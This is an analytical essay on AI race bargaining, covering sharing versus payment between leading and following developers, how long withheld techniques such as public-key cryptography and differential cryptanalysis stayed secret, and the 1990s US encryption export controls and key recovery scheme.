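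If α is between about 0.33 and 0.5, the distant follower would keep racing, so the leader shares, however large the gap, to avoid the failures that the follower's research would cause. If α is above 0.5 and the gap is large, the leader would lose more by sharing than it would gain by avoiding those failures. In the example, α is 0.9, well above 0.5, so only a fairly close race produces a bargain. If α is too high, no gap produces one.

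The paper's first proposition states the general result that a large enough gap prevents a race if α is at or below some threshold, but not if α is above it. The threshold depends heavily on how much harm failures do. In the example, if the expected harm from each state's failures rose from 0.25 to 0.45 a period, the leader would be willing to share at any gap. So a leader that is far ahead may still keep its word if it fears a careless rival enough.

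This is the more plausible reason to expect a runaway leader in AI to share. AI research has large commercial benefits, so a follower that cannot win the race still has good reason to do research. The leader's view of accident risk then matters more than how far ahead it is.

A follower also has to know how far behind it is. In *Share to Scare* (Jansen, 2026), a firm sometimes shares a technology without any bargain to show its competitor that it is stronger than the competitor thought, but the competitor then copies the technology and becomes stronger too. A leader that publishes some of its work may therefore be trying to discourage rivals rather than bargaining for their restraint.

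### What can each side hide?

In the basic model, each state sees everything the other does. *The IAEA Solution* relaxes this in two ways, both worked out numerically.

In one version of the model, the follower can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. Making much use of its own findings would expose it, as would a failure. For some parameter values, the follower still gains by cheating, and a leader that foresees this never agrees to share. The bargain holds if the decisive technology is likely to be many periods away, or if failures are likely or damaging enough to deter secret research. Stafford and Trager add that a little cheating might even help, since a follower may be more willing to join if it can continue some research.

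In the other version, the follower cannot see whether the leader has made a discovery. A promise to share each one would be useless, so the leader instead shares one every *K* periods. The gap between them then depends on luck, and after a long run without discoveries, the leader may have nothing left to share. The follower cannot tell this from cheating, so the bargain collapses even though nobody broke it. The bargain can still be worth making if discoveries are moderately frequent and moderately valuable, and each has a low chance of being decisive.

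These results show that a bargain can survive without inspection of one side. But the other side's conduct is fully visible in every version, so the results don't show that a bargain can survive when both sides have secrets, as rival states normally do.

Other models suggest that secrecy does more damage when both parties are supposed to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can limit their speed to the pace of safety research, under the threat that racing will resume if either speeds up. If each can see the other's progress, this works whenever both firms do better by pacing than by racing. But if new models stay internal for some time before outsiders see them, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. Restraint holds at any delay if the risk of disaster is high enough, only at short enough delays if the risk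 is intermediate, and not at all if the risk is low.

The leader may be most tempted to conceal its progress near the end. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), a firm that succeeds early discloses the result at once, but one that succeeds late hides it and waits for its opponent to quit. The opponent doesn't know whether the problem can be solved, so news of a success would encourage it to continue.

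However, monitoring can deter cheating without being close to perfect. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that both pause AI development and pay for inspections. In the main example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1 if its rival finds out in time and resumes racing. A 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, and cautions that a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

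All this assumes each side believes the other will respond sensibly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also considers firms that suspect their rival will keep racing whatever happens. If trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster strikes, even though each would stop if it were sure the other would.

### Sharing, payment and access through an interface

The leader could pay the follower to stop its research. A single large payment fails because the follower can take the money and continue its research. Regular payments seem safer, and in some cases they work where sharing know-how does not. But the follower learns nothing while it is being paid, so each discovery the leader makes puts the follower further behind and weakens its threat to resume racing.

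Suppose the follower would give up racing once it was five discoveries behind. At a gap of five, the leader stops sharing know-how because the follower has already given up. At a gap of four, the follower knows that the leader's next discovery will end the sharing. If discoveries come quickly, the follower would rather start racing now, while it still has some chance. The leader expects this, so it refuses to share know-how at a gap of four either. The same reasoning applies at three and at every smaller gap, so the two states never make a deal.

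Sharing avoids this because the gap never grows. The follower can resume racing from the same position at any time, so the leader always has a reason to keep its promise. *The IAEA Solution* finds that sharing works and payment fails when ordinary discoveries come fast but the decisive technology is a long way off. If discoveries are slow, payments can last because even the final period of payment is long enough to be worth having. An advantage of payment over sharing is that the follower falls behind, so an unexpected event becomes less likely to bring it back into the race.

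Research on nuclear bargaining points to the same weakness. Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, asks whether deals that buy out another state's weapons programme are credible in the long run. According to Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), such deals exist because a state that could build weapons can extract concessions without building them. The state may still build them, among other reasons, because it expects to lose the ability later. That state is in the same position as the follower that expects its payments to end.

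A leader could also offer the follower structured access, for example through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. Stafford and Trager mention this in a footnote but do not model it. One can infer from their results that it would work more like payment than like sharing know-how. The follower would get the benefits of the technology but learn little about how to make it, so the gap in know-how would keep growing. In time, the leader could add conditions or end the service with little fear of a renewed race. A follower that foresaw this would have reason to refuse the offer or continue its own research.

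The comparison isn't exact. A follower with access to a strong AI model can use it for research, or learn from its answers how to train its own model, and so fall behind more slowly. The service may also cost the leader very little, so the leader has less reason to withdraw it than to stop a cash payment. Even so, the better structured access protects the leader's know-how, the less the follower can do if the leader changes the terms.

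### How much depends on the assumptions?

The model requires a unit of knowledge, but real research doesn't come in units. *The IAEA Solution* suggests that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose agreed milestones on a schedule. A date is easier to check, but a fixed delay doesn't keep the capability gap constant. In Gan's scenario, AI progress speeds up so much that the leader covers the second half of the capability scale in the last three of 18 months. A follower six months behind would be close to the leader at the start and more than half the scale behind at the end. By then the leader might prefer to stop sharing.

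A more doubtful assumption is that the follower can stop research for 20 periods and then resume at full strength. A real laboratory that stopped would lose staff and tacit knowledge. Its threat to race would then weaken even if the gap stayed constant, and sharing would start to have the same problem as payment.

Growing computing power has the opposite effect. In Gan's main example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of a pause. After two years of pausing, it would need less than six, because it would have more computing power to apply to the same gap. The countries therefore need more and more monitoring to deter cheating, and after month 18.9 that monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. If both also commit to the same amount of safety research, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and the agreement can last until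 month 25.5. These dates depend on invented payoffs and costs, but regardless of those numbers, a bargain that suits both sides today may stop suiting one of them even if neither has cheated and the gap hasn't changed.

The model also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader except what the leader chooses to share. Gan assumes that discoveries spread by themselves, and faster when the gap is wide. Gan's calibration starts from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the follower is about six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Catching up would take that much longer only if most of the follower's progress had been coming from the leader, and in Gan's calibration the share is 81 percent. That figure is derived from the assumptions, not measured, but if it is even roughly right, the follower already gets much of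 what the leader would offer without a deal. Leaks also help in a way that neither paper discusses, because they stop the gap from growing without limit, so a follower that accepts money or interface access keeps more of its ability to race.

If there is a third developer, the leader can no longer be certain of winning when the follower stops, and the follower may be able to get the know-how elsewhere. Technology markets show how this can happen. *The Licensing Dilemma* (Fosfuri, 2006) describes the ordinary trade-off in which a firm that licenses its technology earns fees but creates a competitor. If another firm would supply that competitor anyway, refusing to license loses the fees without preventing the competition. *Divide and Conquer* (Minnich, 2026) argues that when an industry has more firms and uneven market shares, the weaker firms have strong incentives to hand over technology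 in return for access to new markets. An outsider looking for better terms should therefore try the weaker holders of the know-how first.

Restraint can still be possible with more players. According to a note in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, their result on stopping a race holds for any number of firms, provided that each immediately sees when another stops. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models three laboratories, finds that open source aligns each laboratory's incentives with coordination if every finding reaches every laboratory at once. Such sharing removes the advantage of being first, but it also leaves the leader with no know-how to withhold from a laboratory that breaks the rules.

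Finally, the model assumes that shared discoveries are safe because the leader has already tested them. But the follower may use them differently, and knowledge that makes a technology safer can encourage people to take more risks with it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that choose between a powerful version of a technology and a safer, weaker one. A modest safety improvement can lead a state to deploy a version it would otherwise have considered too dangerous, which raises the total risk. A large enough improvement reduces the total risk, and the improvement needed is smaller when the two states are bitter enemies, because they would have deployed the dangerous version anyway.

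The same model is also a reason not to leave a capable enemy slightly behind. A hostile follower just behind the leader may cut corners because it can't win otherwise, while a follower with no realistic chance tends to wait and one that has caught up has less need to gamble. The gap at which a sharing bargain is most likely to hold could therefore also be dangerous if the bargain breaks down.

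## How long does a withheld technique stay out of others' reach?

The holder of a technique can set demanding terms for sharing it only if outsiders would need a long time to develop it themselves. This lead time includes both thinking of the idea and making it work. The second step may take an evening in mathematics, but for an atomic bomb it takes years and a new industry.

The time until an outside team finds a withheld technique depends on how many teams are looking and how likely each is to find it. Suppose *m* teams each find the technique at a rate of *r* per year. The chance that none of them has found it after *t* years is e^(−*mrt*), and the secret lasts 1/(*mr*) years on average. If *r* is 0.1, a single team takes ten years on average, while the first of five teams takes two. Shared training, news that the technique is possible, and hiring someone who has seen it done all raise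 *r*. Theft removes the need to search. Real teams don't work independently at a constant rate, but the model shows how a secret can last for years in a small field and then be lost quickly once the field grows.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armed forces struggled to manage the vast number of keys they needed. Public-key cryptography removes this problem. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second, private key that decrypts it.

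James Ellis worked at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that everyone, including him, thought secure communication was impossible without a shared secret. Then he came across a 1944 Bell Telephone report on a scheme for secure phone calls. The person receiving the call adds noise to the line and subtracts it afterwards, so an eavesdropper hears only noise even though the callers share no secret. The scheme was impractical, but it showed Ellis that a shared secret was not always necessary. He then proved in a few minutes that written messages could work in a similar way, and he wrote up the proof in January 1970.

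Ellis couldn't find a practical method, which he blamed on his weak number theory. Clifford Cocks, a young number theorist, found one in 1973, within six weeks of joining GCHQ. According to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, a colleague described the problem to him one afternoon and he worked out the basis of a solution overnight. In his method, the recipient multiplies two prime numbers and publishes the product. Decrypting a message requires the primes, which are very hard to recover from the product if they are large enough. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, later devised a simple way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. GCHQ told allied agencies about Cocks's idea but decided it was too expensive to use.

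Outside GCHQ, Ralph Merkle proposed the idea for a course project at Berkeley in the autumn of 1974, but his teacher rejected it. He submitted a paper to a journal in August 1975, and he quotes the expert referee's objection that sending key information in the clear is "extremely dangerous". The journal took almost three years to publish the paper. Whitfield Diffie also believed it couldn't be done, and said so to a friend who told him about Merkle's scheme. But he then went back to the problem, and Merkle's *The development of Public Key Cryptography* quotes him as saying that Merkle therefore played "a very critical role".

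Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the general idea in June 1976, and that November they published a method for agreeing on keys that was essentially Williamson's. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman wrote up the method now known as RSA, of which Cocks's version is a special case.

GCHQ therefore had a workable method three years and four months before outsiders did. It kept its role secret for 24 years, until December 1997. The early dates come from GCHQ's own papers, but Diffie accepts the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

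Secrecy may also have slowed GCHQ down. GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, while open researchers got from Diffie and Hellman's first paper to RSA in ten months. Cocks solved the problem almost as soon as he heard of it, so GCHQ lost much of that time because the problem had not reached the right person. Publication put the problem in front of many more mathematicians. In October 1977 Merkle and Hellman presented another type of public-key scheme. Ellis admits that GCHQ had not anticipated it, though he considers it weak.

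### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for commercial use, around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977. Coppersmith, one of its designers, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had known about a powerful method of attack that nobody had published.

The method, differential cryptanalysis, uses pairs of messages that differ in a way the attacker has chosen. The attacker follows this difference through the cipher. When the cipher mixes in the secret key, it changes both messages in the same way, so the key cancels out of the difference. Some starting differences lead to particular later differences unusually often. By collecting enough pairs that show the expected pattern, the attacker can work out parts of the key.

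IBM's designers chose the cipher's internal tables to weaken these patterns. For any given input difference, at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs produce the same output difference. As a result, the best attack Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later found requires the victim's machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing.

IBM published the DES cipher but not the reasons for its design. After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), the team withheld them because they would have revealed the technique, which works against many other ciphers. This secrecy led many people to suspect a hidden weakness in DES. Coppersmith, who had an obvious interest in dispelling that suspicion, wrote partly to do so. But DES resists an attack that no outsider described for another 16 years, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the designers hadn't known about it.

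Outsiders began to catch up in 1988. Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, and Biham and Shamir started their own investigation. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, shortly before Biham and Shamir published several papers. The manuscript of their *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* is dated July 19, 1990.

| Technique | Holder | Outsiders | Lag |
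|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Merkle, autumn 1974 | Almost 5 years |
| Same idea, presented openly | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption using two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months or more |
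| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, July 1990 | About 16 years |

Two of these lags are probably underestimates. Williamson thought of his method well before writing it up, though after his first scheme of January 1974, so the true lag could be up to about two years and ten months. Coppersmith dates only IBM's knowledge of differential cryptanalysis, and the NSA may have known of it earlier.

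Differential cryptanalysis may have stayed secret much longer than public-key cryptography because DES was the obvious cipher to attack, and IBM had strengthened it against this method. This is a likelier explanation than the small number of people outside governments who studied ciphers professionally in the 1970s, since that affected public-key cryptography equally. Anyone who tried differential cryptanalysis on DES would have made little progress and might have given up. The first published results were against FEAL, a weaker cipher. A holder can therefore sometimes extend its lead by protecting the targets that outsiders are most likely to test.

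### How common is reinvention?

We know about both cases because outsiders found the technique and the holder later admitted to having had it first. If nobody had reinvented it, the holder might still be keeping it secret, so famous cases make reinvention look more certain than it is.

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Robert K. Merton, another sociologist, examined 264 such cases in the early 1960s and argued that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries appear to have a single author only because others gave up when they saw the result in print. If Merton is right, published science understates how often outsiders would reinvent a secret technique, because they would not see it in print and stop looking.

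Chance alone can lead several people to the same discovery, so repeated discovery doesn't prove that every discovery was bound to happen. The historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, about 368 apples are left untouched (missed discoveries), 368 have one hand on them, and 264 have two or more (multiple discoveries).

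The holder's odds are worse than those totals suggest. If a man has grabbed an apple, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one of the other 999 men has grabbed it too. This figure assumes as many men as apples. With only 100 men and the same 1,000 apples, it falls to about 9 percent. The model also doesn't estimate how long the second discovery takes.

### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

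From 1940 the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret, and it withheld their patents while the orders were in force. Army records list 11,182 such orders up to June 1945, and about one in 25 wartime patent applications received one. The share was much higher in some fields. Among applications that eventually became patents, orders covered 71 percent of those in cryptography and 61 percent of those in radar, each in the year when its share peaked.

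Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used these orders to study how secrecy affects later invention. Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents would mislead. But the government lifted nearly all the orders at once, on November 30, 1945, so inventions from early in the war had generally stayed secret longer. Secret applications from 1940 took about two and a half years longer to become patents than ordinary ones in the same field, while those from 1945 took hardly any longer. Gross compared secret patents with ordinary ones from the same field and year, and looked at how the difference changed over the war.

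For inventors who had no contract with the government's wartime research office, longer secrecy meant less follow-on work. After adjustment, secret patents from 1945, which stayed secret for less time, were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The difference appears mainly in citing patents filed three or four years afterwards and then fades. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but didn't cause people to forget the originals for good. Gross detected no effect for the office's contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers.

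The secrecy orders also seem to have kept inventions secret. Gross took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents and tracked their use in other patents and in books. Until 1945, words from secret patents spread no faster than words from other patents. When the orders ended, use of the words from secret patents jumped.

This is good evidence that a government can keep thousands of inventions out of public view for a few years, but it doesn't directly measure lead time. A second American who invented the same radar circuit would probably have received a secrecy order too, so the orders could have hidden reinvention as well as prevented it. American patents also can't show what German engineers knew. Officials could lift an order if they found that the enemy had comparable technology, but they seldom did so before 1945 and tended to leave orders in place to be safe.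 How long a document stays secret is also a poor guide to lead time. For example, two wartime applications for cryptographic inventions stayed secret until 2000.

Secrecy also harmed the holder's own side. When a large share of a firm's inventions in a field was declared secret, the firm was less likely to patent in that field afterwards, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. Some firms may have switched to trade secrecy, but Gross thinks it more likely that they cut back on research, because small firms reacted most strongly and large ones would have found trade secrecy easier.

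### Can outsiders copy skill?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that weapons design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people carry with them, so a bomb can't be set down on a few sheets of paper as a cipher can. They conclude that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would face something like the task of inventing them the first time.

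The main evidence in Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* is how long copying took. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, which had not yet been tested. Soviet designers set out to copy it with Stalin's full backing, but they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

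Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, adds an example from within the United States. When the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its staff could read everything their colleagues at Los Alamos had written, yet their first two tests failed, partly because they were trying novel designs. It takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 such people. With so few experts, a holder can lose a lot if one leaves. A. Q. Khan, for example, reportedly took knowledge of gas centrifuges from a European company to Pakistan.

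One objection is that the Soviet Union lacked much besides skill. It had to build an entire nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, and the United States and its allies had bought up most of the high-quality uranium ore. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years even without spies, and that spying saved only a little time. This could be because the stolen documents left out the skills that mattered, but it could equally be because a shortage of plutonium was holding up the Soviet programme, which would have gained little from any kind of information. The four-year delay is consistent with both explanations.

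The Soviet programme got written help from a published source as well as from spies. Five days after bombing Hiroshima, the American government released the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb. The report left out many technical details, but Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve and a guide to separating uranium. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American project, thought only the details needed protecting. His critics feared that even the outline would save a rival time. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin's judgement that the critics were "more right than wrong".

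Livermore tested how far public information could take a newcomer by recruiting three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons and asking them to design an atomic bomb from unclassified material. They succeeded, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. But they didn't have to produce plutonium or machine any parts, and much of the tacit knowledge lies in that kind of work. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that someone willing to take shortcuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly.

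Tacit knowledge can also become less of an obstacle with time. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, each laboratory needed a technician skilled at running it. Later, laboratories could buy a machine that did the work. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure, but probably doesn't stop it. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. Tacit knowledge may keep a technique out of others' reach for extra years, but the holder can't count on that advantage once someone starts selling equipment that replaces the skill.

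It is unclear whether AI development depends more on ideas or on skill. A spy could easily pass on a simple idea for a better algorithm, but *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that an experienced researcher's sense of which projects are worth pursuing would be much harder to steal.

### Two discoveries in December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased AI models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. This denies the methods to outsiders, since the companies named no terms on which anyone else could learn them.

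Two companies made such discoveries within months of each other, which suggests a short lead time, at least among laboratories with similar models. Suppose the second discovery came within six months of the first. The chance of that was about 5 percent if a laboratory of this kind makes such discoveries at a rate of 0.1 a year, and about 63 percent if the rate is 2 a year. This evidence alone would then favour the higher rate by about 13 to 1.

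However, the companies haven't said that they found the same weaknesses. If they found different ones, both can find weaknesses of this sort, but neither has reinvented the other's discovery, and each may still have a secret that nobody else knows. Without dates, outsiders can't calculate a lag as they can for Cocks and RSA. The word "separately" also doesn't rule out that either team had heard the other was making progress, which might have encouraged it to keep looking.

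The two companies are also unusually alike, since both have some of the strongest models in the world and deliberately test what those models can do in cryptography. Their success is little evidence about a developer with weaker models, whose lag would depend partly on how soon it could get a comparable one. The two successes also don't show how many other laboratories tried and failed.

The announcement may shorten the lead, because other researchers now know that there is something to find. Ellis and Diffie returned to a problem they had thought hopeless after learning something similar, but this hint is much vaguer than theirs because the companies didn't identify the algorithms. The companies also had good reason to speak up, since people who rely on vulnerable systems need to know to replace them. They warn that "American labs are not the only research labs", and cite the cryptographer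 Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

In this case the secret only has to last until people have switched to newer cryptography without these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. American and British authorities are aiming for the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). The lag need not match the one between Cocks and RSA, but even if outsiders took that long after the announcement, they would have the methods by April 2030.

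## Did encryption export controls bring companies into key recovery?

By the 1990s anyone could learn modern encryption from a textbook, so governments could not withhold the know-how, but the American government could still withhold permission to export products that used encryption. From the end of 1996 it offered limited export permission to companies that promised to build key recovery, an encryption design that lets an authorised third party, such as a government, obtain the decryption key. Dozens of companies promised, but they mostly didn't build what the government had in mind, and it dropped the condition two years later.

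The government bargained with American companies that already had the technique and lacked only permission to sell it abroad. The foreign customers, who would have had to use products with key recovery, had no part in the deal. The episode is therefore a better test of conditional offers in general than of offers of know-how.

### What did the United States control?

According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, American law before late 1996 treated encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about 65,000 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion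 keys a second, fast enough to try every 40-bit key in 12 seconds. Trying every 128-bit key at that speed would take about 10^20 years.

The controls' main purpose was to preserve intelligence collection simply by keeping strong encryption from foreign users, since spies can read less foreign traffic if more of it is well encrypted. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study based partly on discussions with senior officials, lists delaying the worldwide spread of strong cryptography as a primary aim.

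Americans could use any encryption they liked at home. But a company that wanted to sell abroad had to either make a separate, weaker version for export or sell the weaker version to everyone. Netscape, for example, offered its web browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and 40-bit encryption elsewhere.

The government also tried to control know-how. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and barred Americans from helping foreigners develop controlled products without a licence. The rule covered source code on a disk but not in a printed book. In 1997, volunteers in Europe rebuilt PGP, an American email encryption program, by scanning books that contained its source code.

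### What did the government offer?

The same rule contained the offer. The table shows what an American company could export from January 1997.

| Product | Condition | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | A single government review, which could take as little as seven days | No end date |
| Products with keys of up to 56 bits and no key recovery | An approved plan to build or market key recovery, renewed every six months | Until the end of 1998 |
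| Key recovery products of any strength | A single review, and a recovery agent acceptable to the government | No end date |
| Other encryption products | A licence, decided case by case | Set by the licence |

A company could therefore gain something at once by making a plan, and more by carrying it out. Companies that did nothing stood to lose. According to *key recovery*, a page by EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the scheme, the scheme would have prohibited exports without key recovery after two years. The rule did let companies keep supporting existing customers and sell them more copies under licence.

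In a typical key recovery design, the sender's software encrypts a message with a new key. It then encrypts a copy of that key so that only a recovery agent can read it, and attaches the copy to the message. An official with a court order takes the copy to the agent, who decrypts it.

Under the government's strict criteria, a product's encryption could not work until officials could recover the key "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user". The product could exchange messages with one that lacked key recovery only if officials could still read the traffic in at least one direction. The key recovery agent could be the customer's own organisation, but the government had to approve it. The agent's staff needed either a clean criminal record and a favourable credit check, or an American security clearance.

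### Who accepted, and what did they build?

Twelve companies had submitted plans after two months and 33 after seven, and the government had rejected none by then. In a February 1998 speech, William Reinsch, the official in charge, said his bureau had approved 47 plans and was considering five more (reproduced in Young, 1998, *BXA, UK Ban, McCain-Kerrey*). *I@W/ZDNN exclusive* (Rodger, 1998), a news report from the same month, gives a figure of more than 60 companies.

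Many firms also joined the Key Recovery Alliance, an industry group. Its founding announcement in October 1996, *High-Tech Leaders Join*, lists 11 members, including Apple, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Sun. Another 29 had joined by December, according to *KRA_gak* (1996). The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1998) lists later members, including the foreign companies Toshiba, NEC and Ireland's Baltimore Technologies.

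These lists are a poor guide to commitment. According to a 1999 Department of Justice notice, Apple was no longer a member, and the alliance corrected an earlier filing that had mistakenly listed Intel and Sun, although Sun was one of the founders. Back (1997) reported in *NA/McAfee pulls out of KRAP* that Network Associates, a security company, withdrew in December 1997 after buying the maker of PGP. It was back on the list a year later, having bought another member, Trusted Information Systems.

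By February 1998 the alliance had given up on some of the features the government most wanted. Rodger reports that it was no longer developing key recovery for telephone calls, and that its members would not build systems that handed over keys without telling the user. That contradicted the government's criteria. Stephen Walker, the head of Trusted Information Systems, said, "We're not building a key recovery specification for Louis Freeh," referring to the director of the FBI.

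*The Key Recovery Alliance* (Frith, 1999), by the alliance's president, describes what the group had done in two and a half years. It had written papers on business needs and public policy, advised governments, and drafted technical specifications so that different companies' products could work together. More specifications were still awaiting release, and members were only beginning to prepare trials with customers, although the two-year offer had already expired.

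Individual companies did more. IBM built key recovery into KeyWorks, a toolkit that other programs could use for encryption, partly to satisfy import and export rules. The offer produced some products, but not the worldwide network of recovery agents the government had set out to create.

The government gave companies most of the reward in advance, since they could export 56-bit products as soon as it approved their plans and the expensive work came later. The six-monthly renewals should have stopped companies from doing nothing after approval, but a regulator can check progress on a plan more easily than it can check whether anyone will buy the result.

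### What did buyers want?

Businesses wanted to be able to recover some of their data. If an employee encrypts the company's accounts and then loses the key or leaves, the company needs another way in. A phone call or a message in transit is different because the sender can repeat it if something goes wrong. An advisory group to the President's Export Council drew this distinction in September 1998, reporting that key recovery was finding a market for stored business data but not for communications. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) reprint the group's findings in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*.

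The police and intelligence agencies most wanted access to communications, and they wanted it without the user's knowledge. Businesses wanted to hold the spare keys themselves. Network Associates agreed with its customers, and it sold data recovery to companies but refused to put it in products for individuals.

The advisory group also thought the policy had made American products harder to sell, including those without key recovery. Foreign governments and competitors were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door. The group thought they were misreading the policy, perhaps deliberately, but regretted that the government had supplied "such a large and easily wielded stick". The group's parent committee included privacy groups and law enforcement officials as well as exporters, so the complaint did not come from industry alone.

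### Did other governments go along?

The United States tried to persuade its allies to demand key recovery too, because customers would then have had no major source of encryption without it. It had little success.

In March 1997 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted guidelines on cryptography. They allow national policies to give governments lawful access to keys, but include a caveat that this is not advice for or against such laws. Young (1997) circulated a press report in which Marc Rotenberg of EPIC, who had advised the OECD, said that its members had explicitly rejected the American proposal. Stewart Baker, a former NSA official in the American delegation, largely agreed, though he put it more diplomatically. He thought the United States had done more to raise awareness than to win an endorsement of key recovery.

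The other forum was the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 33 governments coordinated export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 1998 they agreed to lift controls on products with keys of up to 56 bits and to control mass-market software with keys longer than 64 bits, which many of them had not controlled before. This was a partial success for the United States, and GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by civil liberties groups, warned that it might undo some earlier liberalisation. But the agreement did not favour products with key recovery, and it exempted software in the public domain.

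Some allies had already made the American offer less valuable. According to the advisory group, Germany was approving 56-bit exports to almost any country by 1996. After the United States let companies that promised key recovery export 56-bit products, Canada and apparently Britain allowed 56-bit exports more or less unconditionally. A foreign bank could then get encryption of the same strength from a supplier that had not promised key recovery.

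### How many products did foreigners make?

Hoffman and colleagues tried to count the alternatives by posting a call for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, going through trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searching the web. By May 1999 they had found 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than DES.

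Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of this work, and two of the five authors worked for the research division of Network Associates. Nobody seems to have disputed the count. In *Encryption*, a 1999 report defending the controls, the Commerce Department compared the 1997 total of 656 foreign products with 963 American ones. It argued that American products were generally better and still dominated the market. Hoffman's team had obtained some of the foreign products and judged them comparable on average.

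The two sides could disagree because a count of products doesn't measure how many people use each one. A program with ten users counts as much as Netscape's browser. The increase of 149 products also includes both new products and old ones that the team had just discovered. The advisory group warned that counting foreign products was not an accurate way to measure the effect of the controls.

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the exercise to show that criminals could easily avoid any product with a compulsory back door. They gathered about 600 products by appealing for entries on Schneier's security blog and in his newsletter, and found more in app stores, on Wikipedia and on GitHub. Of the 865 products in total, 304 were American, 546 came from 54 other countries, and 15 had no identifiable country. The largest foreign producers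 were Germany with 112, Britain with 54 and Canada with 47.

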